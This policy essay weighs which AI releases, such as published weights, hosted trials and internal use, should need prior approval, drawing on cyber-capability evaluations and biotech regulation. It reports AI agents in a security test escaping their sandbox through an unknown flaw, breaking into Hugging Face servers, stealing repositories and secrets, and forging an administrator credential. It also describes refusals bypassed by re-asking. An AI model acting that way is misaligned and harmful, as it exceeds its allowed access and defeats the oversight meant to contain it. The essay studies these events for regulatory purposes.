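Malicious software written with a hosted model keeps working after the provider withdraws the model. Similarly, a hosted model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon fails the restoration part of the test, even if the provider could turn it off in a minute, because turning it off would not undo the harm it had already enabled. Launching such a model should require prior approval, even if it is only hosted.

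The Hugging Face breach shows that stopping AI agents does not undo what they have already done. OpenAI could stop its agents, but by then they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. A company can rebuild a server and change a password, but copied code becomes private again only if someone finds and deletes every copy. Axios also reports that a different model, in a separate test on the same day as one of these intrusions, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

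A copy of a model's abilities can also outlast the model's withdrawal. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. DeepSeek published six smaller models distilled from R1 alongside it in January 2025. DeepSeek had full access to the original, which makes distillation easier, but a rival can try to distill a hosted model without access to its weights by asking it many questions. The rival's copy keeps working after the provider shuts down the original.

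Distillation makes part of a recoverable action irreversible, and how large a part depends on speed. Suppose a rival needs a million answers to make a useful copy and has 500 accounts that each collect 400 answers a day. It finishes in five days. If the provider notices on day five and withdraws the model on day six, as in the example of the hosted feature, the rival already has the answers it needs.

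Limits on use slow distillation, and so does hiding the model's reasoning, because the copy then has less to learn from. The copy is also usually weaker than the original, and it may lack the dangerous ability if the provider's filters block the relevant answers. Distillation is therefore a reason to ask, before a hosted trial of a very capable model, how much output an outsider could collect before anyone noticed, but not a reason to treat hosting like publication.

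### Whether unreleased models matter more than open weights

OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A growing number of people think regulators should focus more on models like this than on open-weight models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the main danger is AI that improves AI until nobody can contain the result. On this view, open-weight models aren't capable enough to start that process, and most of the organisations that might try lack the computing power. The leading companies have the computing power and much better models, which they use before anyone outside sees them. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

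Others with less at stake have made parts of the argument. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of public release, because a company that uses its best model to speed up its research is also deciding what it will release later, and when. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people at the two companies want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

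A company can delete every copy of a model it keeps internal, which nobody can do once the weights are published. The case for worrying about internal models is instead that outsiders can't see the harm and that the effects build up. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), external checks at the end of 2025 still left out most of the risk from models in use before release. And if a model helps to design its successor, deleting the model leaves the successor in place.

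*Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months, and presents this as reassuring because the leading companies would have that long to warn everyone about a danger before open models caught up. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Companies' internal models have a longer lead, because they are ahead of the closed models on sale. But if the pattern holds, whatever a company can do privately today will soon be possible with open models that nobody can recall, and the lead is useful only if a warning reaches someone outside the company.

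So internal use for AI research belongs on the list of candidates for prior approval. Open-weight release stays on the list because a published model is hard to recall, though danielms may well be right about which of the two is more urgent.

Most internal use, such as summarising a meeting, is harmless, so requiring approval for all of it would be a mistake. Companies have already written thresholds that a regulator could borrow. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes one company's, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model has passed such a threshold, the company could be required to get approval before giving it control over training runs, access to the monitoring system or a connection to the internet.

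The rule should name those permissions and avoid the word "deployment". Existing laws often exempt research, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that companies can run a working internal system under that exemption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and a rule about deployment might not have covered that test.

A developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a regulator who demanded evidence of safety before any use would never get it.

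### How biology sorts by containment

Biologists have the same problem with genetically modified organisms, and the European Union deals with it through two directives. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms. It requires laboratories to limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment, with stricter measures for higher classes of work. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) covers deliberate release, which it defines as introducing a modified organism into the environment without such measures. Because the law classifies the action, the same bacterium can fall under either directive, depending on whether it is used in a sealed tank or a field.

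The 2001 directive justifies the stricter treatment on the grounds that organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of a release "may be irreversible". Anyone planning a release must assess the environmental risk, send the national authority a dossier that includes an emergency plan, and wait for its consent. The assessment has to consider cumulative long-term effects, which is the build-up question. Developers are supposed to reduce containment and increase scale in steps, taking each step only if the results of the last one justify it. On recall, the directive says only that people should look for ways to retrieve the organisms if the risk turns out to be severe.

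Two of its details would transfer well to AI. Making a modified organism available to others counts as placing it on the market even if it is free, so under an equivalent AI rule, a developer couldn't avoid approval by offering its model as a free download. But supplying an organism to someone who will keep it contained does not count, so a developer could share weights with a secure outside laboratory without the approval it would need to publish them.

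Gene drives are the hardest case for this way of sorting. A gene drive is a genetic element that more offspring inherit than normal, so that it can spread through a wild population by itself. Early laboratory results suggested that one could carry a gene through nearly 100% of a population of yeast, fruit flies or mosquitoes. National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), from the main US scientific advisory body, adapted a testing pathway from the World Health Organization:

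- Phase 0 is preparation. Researchers set the thresholds for success in advance. One hypothetical example is that fewer than 1% of the organisms interbreed with related species over ten generations.
- Phase 1 takes place in laboratories and cages, and includes work on ways to reverse the drive.
- Phase 2 moves to field sites that restrict spread, such as islands or large outdoor enclosures.
- Phase 3 is a series of releases into the open environment.
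- Phase 4 is long-term surveillance.

The irreversible step comes between phases 2 and 3, even though the phases look evenly spaced. Researchers can limit an ordinary field trial by its length or by the number of organisms, but a gene drive will probably persist and spread however few they release. Releasing a gene drive or model weights in stages doesn't make the release reversible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that opening access gradually lets developers and defenders monitor uptake at each step. As with the 1% trial in the two-period example, this works only until somebody passes the weights on.

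The pathway also gives a sensible standard for promises to repair harm later. In principle, a second gene drive could restore the original gene. By 2016 researchers had shown this only in the laboratory, and even a successful reversal would leave the editing machinery in the organism's genome. The National Academies wanted researchers to study such remedies before any field trial, and to set up monitoring before a release, because drives spread quickly. A developer who expects a future defence to limit the harm from published weights should likewise have to show that the defence works.

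The comparison with software is imperfect in several ways, and some of the differences make AI look easier to control. Weights spread mostly because people choose to copy them, so the law can deter at least the large hosting sites. A software company can also send a patch around the world overnight, which no ecologist can do. Some models run only on server-scale hardware, which limits their spread roughly as an unsuitable climate limits an organism's, but this barrier is weak because hardware improves and people find ways to shrink models.

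AI models are also harder to test than organisms. A field trial uses the organism that people will release, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so tests on the original are less informative about the versions that will circulate. OpenAI tested retrained versions of gpt-oss, but could cover only the methods its staff thought of.

Hosting also doesn't match containment very well. Contained use means limiting contact with the general population, whom a public chatbot is meant to serve. Hosting is closer to a release that the owner can call back. Only internal use resembles work in a sealed laboratory, provided the barrier holds.

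Laboratory barriers are built to contain organisms, which don't look for software flaws as AI agents can. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in a tool inside their testing environment and used it to reach the internet. A regulator who applies biology's containment classes to AI should therefore have someone test the barrier against a model at least as capable as the one it is meant to hold.

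## Releasing model weights, the main candidate for prior approval

Nobody can recall model weights once they are openly released, so people who want prior approval for anything in AI usually start there. But a new release may add little to what people can already download, so a regulator has to consider how much difference it makes as well as how final it is.

### Why a release is final

A developer that publishes weights gives up the controls that come with hosting, and attackers can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but copies of the old one still work, and someone who wants to misuse it has no reason to switch. For these reasons, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model "persistent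 and irreversible".

Attackers often don't need to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. In joint testing with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite research in which well-meaning people damaged a model's safety training while adapting it to their own needs, and standard tests often missed the damage. They also doubt that licences help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

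Some users want a model because nobody can take it back. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that a provider can't change or retire a model its users depend on. A hospital that has checked a model against its own records can keep using that same model for years.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers usually add safeguards late in training by teaching the model to refuse. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and retraining can bring it out again. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on keeping that knowledge out from the start instead. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered in several stages to remove material relevant to biological threats.

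The filtered models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text (about 225 million words). Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. An attacker with suitable hardware could do that much retraining on such a small model, so the protection comes mostly from the difficulty of finding enough text on the subject. Filtering also worked well with circuit-breaking, a later training step that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful.

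This is the most encouraging result so far for publishing capable models safely, but it has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The developer has to filter the data before training, so the method doesn't work on a model that is already trained. The result may not hold for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens, but a model's hacking ability comes largely from its programming ability, which many customers pay for.

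According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot cut the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro after training it and before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch in describing how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws.

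AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that even after the cut, the model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated network attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Writing exploits is only one part of an attack on a network, so Moonshot may have reduced that skill and left the others intact. Retraining might also restore that skill. Moonshot can't reduce any skills in the original Kimi K3, because it published those weights in July.

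In the two-period example, a durable safeguard lowers p, the probability that the product is dangerous. It does not change f, the probability that withdrawal fails, which is still 1. The regulator should therefore credit a safeguard only as far as someone has tested it, and should ask how much retraining it survived, who did the retraining, and whether they could choose any method.

### How far open models trail closed ones

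Marginal risk depends on what people can already get, so the debate about open weights often focuses on the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one.

AISI gives open-weight and closed models the same tests, matches each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with a similar score, and counts the months between their releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier, in February.

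The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, just under seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

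AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it comes from fewer tests. A model can also get stuck on a range because it loses track of a long task, even if it knows how to do the next step. The ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success on them is weak evidence that a model could attack a well-guarded network. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

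The July estimate also left open whether open models would keep up if closed models suddenly improved. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made larger gains in hacking than almost any others AISI had tested. In July, the open model Kimi K3 still looked far behind. In the joint test, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. By November, its successor had matched a closed model from June. AISI concluded in December that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held.

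Others have measured the lag differently. The research group Epoch AI keeps a dated series of estimates in *Open-weight models*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights were released to the day a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on an index of general ability.

| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
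|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

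The measured lag depends on the test as well as the ability. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for a test they have seen. A regulator should therefore use a lag measured on the specific ability it is worried about, preferably with tests that developers haven't seen. No figure in the table measures the ability to help with a biological weapon, and there is no good reason to assume that this ability spreads at the same speed as hacking ability.

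### What a block would buy

If other developers are about to publish an equivalent model, a regulator who blocks a release only delays the harm, and the length of the delay depends on whose model was blocked.

If a leading company wanted to publish its best closed model, refusing permission would preserve the whole lag between closed and open models, which AISI estimated in July at four to seven months for hacking. Refusing permission for the best open model would gain less time, because the next one may be only weeks away. GLM-5.2 led the open models on hacking in June 2026. Kimi K3, which did better in the joint test, followed in late July. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Epoch AI ranked it first among open models for hacking in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4. Blocking only one of the first three would have produced a delay of between one month and a little over two.

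Blocking the release of a model may not reduce risk if people can already download a stronger one. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index, became available to download. Delaying Ergo would have made sense only if it was better at something dangerous than its general score suggests. That is possible, since Moonshot had deliberately made Kimi worse at writing exploits.

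If a regulator clears a release because the next one is close behind, every developer can make the same argument. If Moonshot points to Z.ai and Z.ai points to Moonshot, the regulator clears both, although blocking both would have delayed the release of comparable weights much longer than blocking only one. A block is therefore most useful when it covers every developer, and one permissive country can undo it.

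Small increases in capability also add up over successive releases. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 about a month later. A regulator that compared each model only with the one before might have cleared every release from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which now matches a leading closed model from June. The regulator should still compare each model with the newest open one to measure what its release adds, because nobody can take back the earlier models. But it should also compare the model with the best open model from a year earlier, to measure how much the approvals since then have added in total.

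### When a few months are worth having

A delay is worth most if people can use it to prepare. Suppose attackers with a new open model would do harm of 10 a month until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, and the defenders need six months once they have a model of the same strength. If everyone gets the model at once, the total harm is

10 × 6 = 60

If defenders get the model two months before attackers, they need only four more months after publication, and the harm falls from 60 to 40. But if the regulator blocks the release for two months and nobody outside the company can use the model during that time, the harm is still 60 and starts two months later. The regulator should therefore make sure that defenders have access during any delay, either to the blocked model or to a closed one at least as good.

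Project Glasswing gives some evidence of how much early access helps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to compare these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

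The share of flaws that were exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody had attacked, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk's data therefore support the more modest conclusion that early access let defenders find and fix many more flaws without giving attackers more to exploit. Early access may also have prevented attacks that would have come once open models could find the same flaws, but the data can't show that yet.

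Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to the same model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to the developers' own better techniques for directing models and filtering out false alarms.

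Finding a flaw helps defenders only if the fix reaches users before attackers exploit the flaw. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they ship it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on six recent Firefox versions. The model produced a working attack on each within 48 hours, for about $1,000 in computing costs per version. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, despite around $100,000 in spending. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could also build exploits from fixes, including for Windows, whose source code is not public.

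Holding a release for months helps a company that updates all its users within a week much more than it helps a factory owner whose machines never get updates. A regulator deciding how long to hold a release could ask the makers of widely used software how fast their fixes reach most users. It could also ask them to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

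Delaying a release by a few months helps less against biological weapons, because defences against them take longer to develop. The argument for blocking a release then depends on whether anyone else will publish an equivalent model. A refusal could delay access by years if other open developers filter their training data or withhold their models, but otherwise the delay is only a few months, in which defenders can do very little.

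Some people doubt that the head start mattered much even for software. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had come out in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, a model of similar strength, had been available to download for over a month with little visible change. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software.

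Lambert is right that some predictions of disaster look exaggerated so far. But GLM-5.3 came out more than four months after Project Glasswing began, and some of the largest software companies had spent those months fixing flaws. Its release is weak evidence about what would have happened if a similar model had been released in April.

### Steps between hosting and publication

Between keeping a model hosted permanently and publishing its weights immediately, a regulator can choose a staged release. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. Two larger ones followed in May and August. OpenAI published the largest in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.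 Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own reproduction of the largest version in August.

If people had misused the smaller versions, OpenAI could have withheld the larger ones. Releasing a model one size at a time, smallest first, therefore gives some protection that releasing the same weights to more and more people does not. It works only if the large version's dangers can be seen in the small one, and some dangerous abilities may appear only at full size. GPT-2 also shows that a delay by one company has limited effect, since others caught up with the largest version after about six months.

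More recently, developers have staged access by offering a hosted model first. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. By the company's count, its models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

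Moonshot repeated its eleven-day wait with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same wait with Kimi K3 had given CAISI and AISI time to publish a preliminary assessment four days before the planned release of the weights. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark. Eleven days is therefore enough for a first look, but probably too short for outsiders to try retraining the model, which they would need to do to test how well its safeguards last. It is certainly too short for most companies to fix the security flaws a new model can find. A regulator that wanted a useful delay would have to base its length on how long testers and defenders need.

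Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach that lets developers open a model further as they demonstrate more safety. Government institutes would develop the risk thresholds and test methods, and a developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The main advantage is a common standard. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an update to its R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to compare the two models on that risk.

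Tiers could also reduce false blocks. A developer whose model is not approved for full publication could still give the weights to universities or secure laboratories. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the number of recipients should depend on how dangerous the model is and how well the recipients protect its weights.

The most unusual proposal would make publication the normal outcome. American AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on security. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, suggests requiring companies that use the exemption to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass an independent risk evaluation.

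A release schedule could keep marginal risk low if it applied to older models. If open models trail closed ones by seven months at most, releasing a year-old closed model adds little to the hacking ability people can already download. This reasoning is less safe for biology, where an old closed model might still be the first of its kind that anyone can download. A schedule also puts pressure on evaluators, because customers will have planned around the release date. The rule would need to state in advance that a model that fails its evaluation misses its date, and that the company keeps its exemption when this happens.

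### The case for openness

One argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can then check the model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on transparency, requires the weights themselves. A developer could meet much of this need by giving researchers private access, but it would then choose the researchers and may exclude its critics.

Private access also doesn't help people who need a model unexpectedly. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading American models kept those models from helping, according to Axios, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model. A regulator could require closed developers to offer verified defenders a less restricted version. Until such a scheme works quickly enough for a company under attack, open models have an advantage.

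Openness also lowers prices. Any company with servers can offer an open model to its customers, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In AISI's tests, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Low prices are a reason to publish harmless models, but they also help attackers, which is a reason for more care with dangerous ones.

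The economic benefit of releasing model weights is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run, but note that studies of open-weight models are scarce. A regulator trying to estimate the economic cost of wrongly blocking a release would currently have to guess.

Sovereignty matters most outside the United States and China. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers keeps its data in the country and doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two hosted models, customers abroad had no say in it. France supports Mistral, a domestic developer of open models, partly for this reason. A regulator can accommodate this concern for most uses, because a tax office or a school system rarely needs a model that could help with a weapon. Cyber defence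 is harder to accommodate because it requires nearly the same abilities as an attack.

Restricted access also favours the defenders a company chooses. Mosk warns that Project Glasswing created an imbalance in software security between countries. Independent researchers who sell their findings partly offset this by moving on to other firms' code, and they reported about half as many flaws in the chosen firms' code. Still, a hospital in a country without access has the same software flaws as one in California, so a regulator that delays open weights to help defenders should check which defenders benefit.

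The last objection is that temporary precautions become permanent, and companies' behaviour gives this some support. After GPT-2, OpenAI published no open-weight language model until gpt-oss, almost six years later. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

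Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models closed, so their record doesn't prove that a regulator would act the same way. But a regulator has its own motive for delay, because people will blame it if a model it approved does harm, and hardly anyone will notice a useful model that never came out.

A refusal could therefore come with an end date, after which the developer may publish unless the regulator shows again that the model would add significant risk. Given the lag, the limit for hacking might be about six months, since by then people can probably download an equivalent model. If no open model has a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the regulator could keep renewing the refusal until one does.

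## Where to set the cut-off between trial and prior approval

The tests used to decide which releases need approval are sometimes wrong. The right pass mark for a test depends on how well it separates dangerous releases from safe ones, how common dangerous releases are, and how much worse it is to clear a dangerous release than to block a safe one.

### A thousand proposed releases

Suppose developers propose 1,000 releases, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore catches 9, misses 1 and blocks 99 safe releases. Eleven out of twelve flagged releases are safe, even though the test is right 90% of the time, because safe releases far outnumber dangerous ones. Statisticians call the share of dangerous releases the base rate.

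Whether 99 false blocks are too many depends on how much harm a false block does compared with a false clearance. If a false block does 1 unit of harm and a false clearance does K units, then approving everything does 10K units of harm, blocking everything does 990, and following the test does 99 + K. Following the test does less harm than approving everything when K is above 11, and less harm than blocking everything when K is below 891.

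| Dangerous releases per 1,000 | Test accuracy on both groups | Caught | Missed | Safe releases blocked | Following the test is best when K is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 111 and 8,991 |
| 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 | 297 | 42 and 231 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 11 and 891 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 and 9,801 |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1 and 81 |

Both limits on K rise as dangerous releases become rarer. A regulator who thinks a false clearance is 50 times as bad as a false block should use the 90% test if 10 releases in 1,000 are dangerous, but should approve everything if only 1 in 1,000 is. A more accurate test lowers the lower limit and raises the upper one. With 10 dangerous releases in 1,000, a coin toss would put both limits at 99, so it would not help at any value of K.

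K also depends on how long a release is blocked. Suppose a safe model is useful for two years before something better replaces it. A refusal loses all of that use, while a two-month review loses only a twelfth of it, so K is twelve times as high for a review as for a refusal. If K is 100 for a refusal, it is 1,200 for a review, which is above 891. The regulator should then review all 1,000 releases and refuse only some of them, provided the reviews are reliable and it has the resources to do them. The cut-off for requiring prior approval should therefore be much lower than the cut-off for refusing permission.

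### Why there are three zones

The example holds the pass mark fixed. Kaivanto, whose amber band appeared at the start, lets the regulator move it. His model comes from signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy reading counts as a detection. Every product gets a score, and dangerous products score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The model measures how well the evidence separates them by taking the gap between the two averages and dividing it by the spread of scores within a group. The regulator keeps its expected losses lowest by blocking a product when

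L > (1 − p) / (p × K)

Here p is the probability, before the test, that the product is dangerous, and L is how many times more likely its score is if it is dangerous than if it is safe. With p at 1% and K at 99, the right-hand side is 1, so the regulator should block any product whose score is more likely to come from a dangerous product than from a safe one. If K is 990, the right-hand side falls to 0.1, and the regulator should block a product even if its score is five times as likely to come from a safe product (L = 0.2).

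The right-hand side is Kaivanto's ratio of the expected loss from a false block to the expected loss from a false clearance. If this ratio is low enough, nearly every safe product would fail the test, so the regulator should block the product without waiting for the result. If the ratio is high enough, nearly every dangerous product would pass, so the regulator should allow the product at once. The regulator should wait and monitor only when the ratio is between these extremes, because only then could the evidence change the decision.

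The boundaries of the zones depend on how small a chance of changing its mind the regulator is willing to ignore. Suppose it ignores any chance below 1%. If the test ranks a dangerous product above a safe one 64% of the time, the middle zone covers ratios from about 0.28 to 3.6. At 76% it covers 0.06 to 17, and at 92% roughly 0.001 to 770. Better tests therefore widen the middle zone, which reduces the need for outright bans and blanket permission.

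Kaivanto insists that nobody can estimate the two losses without first naming the intervention, because a ban and a two-week hold lead to different losses. The estimate also has to include any harm the intervention causes. When governments phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and others cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A regulator that had blocked GLM-5.2 would have had to count the loss to companies like Hugging Face, which used the model to investigate the break-in it suffered. The option value of waiting counts toward the other loss, the one from a false clearance.

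### What a sandbox changes

The limits on a sandbox are meant to keep Kaivanto's ratio, K, in the middle zone. Suppose K is 2,000 for a full launch, well above the 891 at which the regulator in the first example should block everything. If a supervised trial cuts the relative harm of a false clearance to a twentieth, K falls to 100, and the regulator can decide based on the evidence.

A cap on users wouldn't be enough to lower K. If a trial on 1% of users carried 1% of the harm and brought 1% of the benefit, K would stay at 2,000. K falls because the supervisors can end the trial when harm appears, and because a regulator that blocks the trial also loses what it would have learned from it. Regulators could also learn from giving model weights to 1% of users, but nobody could end that trial.

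Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can handle specific applications of a general-purpose model but not the model itself, because the regulator would have to list endless possible mistakes and the harm each could cause. Careless users misuse the product by accident, malicious users use it in ways its developer never intended, and criminals hijack careless users' accounts. People can also combine several AI tools, or run a model on their own computers in another country. He concludes that sandboxing general-purpose models, if it is workable at all, needs a different theoretical justification.

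This is a good reason not to treat a general-purpose model as a single case, but a weaker reason to keep such models out of trials, because a regulator would need the same missing estimates to approve or ban them. The regulator can shorten the list of possible harms by naming the action and the users, as the reversibility test already requires. For example, five hospitals that use a hosted model to draft discharge letters can write down most of what might go wrong, which nobody could do for an action as broad as releasing the model.

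### When nobody can estimate K

The regulator doesn't need an exact figure for K. In the main example, a regulator whose best guess for K was 99 could be wrong by a factor of nearly nine in either direction and still be right to follow the test.

The choice becomes difficult when the plausible range of K extends past 891. The loss from blocking everything is the same whatever K is, and the losses from the other two policies rise linearly with K, so a regulator that minimises average losses needs only the average value of K. A 1% chance that K is 100,000 adds 1,000 to that average, which is enough by itself to justify blocking everything. A dispute between people who disagree about ordinary harms may therefore depend entirely on whether an extreme case has a probability of 1% or 0.1%, and there is rarely any data on that.

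Regulators who would rather not put a probability on K could compare how much worse each policy might turn out than the best one in hindsight. If K could be anything from 5 to 1,500, the largest possible shortfall is 14,010 for approving everything, 940 for blocking everything and 609 for following the test, so they should follow the test. If the range goes up to 5,000, the figure for following the test rises to 4,109 and blocking everything becomes the safest choice. The choice again depends on the top of the range, so this method doesn't avoid the argument about extreme cases.

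Someone who believes nothing could compensate for a loss in effect sets K to infinity, and then no test is good enough. Kaivanto excludes such values from his model because they rule out any trade-off. He also concedes that interest groups will contest every number the model needs. People who distrust the science act as though the test were no better than chance. Each group then relies on its own view of the costs, and one side demands a ban while the other demands no restrictions.

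A regulator in this position can often do more to change the action than to improve the estimate. It can require a hosted trial before publication, which lowers K for the first decision, or shorten the review, which reduces the harm from a false block. Every cut-off also implies a value of K, and the regulator can publish it, because critics can challenge a number more easily than a claim that a rule is "proportionate".

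### Screening plants at the Australian border

Australia has used a screen like this for imported plants since the late 1990s. Gardeners or farmers want most of the plants, but a few will spread and become weeds, and people rarely manage to eradicate an invasive species once it is established. The Weed Risk Assessment has 49 questions on a plant's distribution, biology, ecology and undesirable traits, according to *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*. Officials admit a plant that scores zero or less and refuse one that scores six or more. Plants in between need further evaluation.

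The screen looks accurate. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) combined results from Australia and six other settings, including Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. On average, the screen correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of plants that don't invade. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reported that a short second screen reduced the share of plants left undecided from 27% to 10%.

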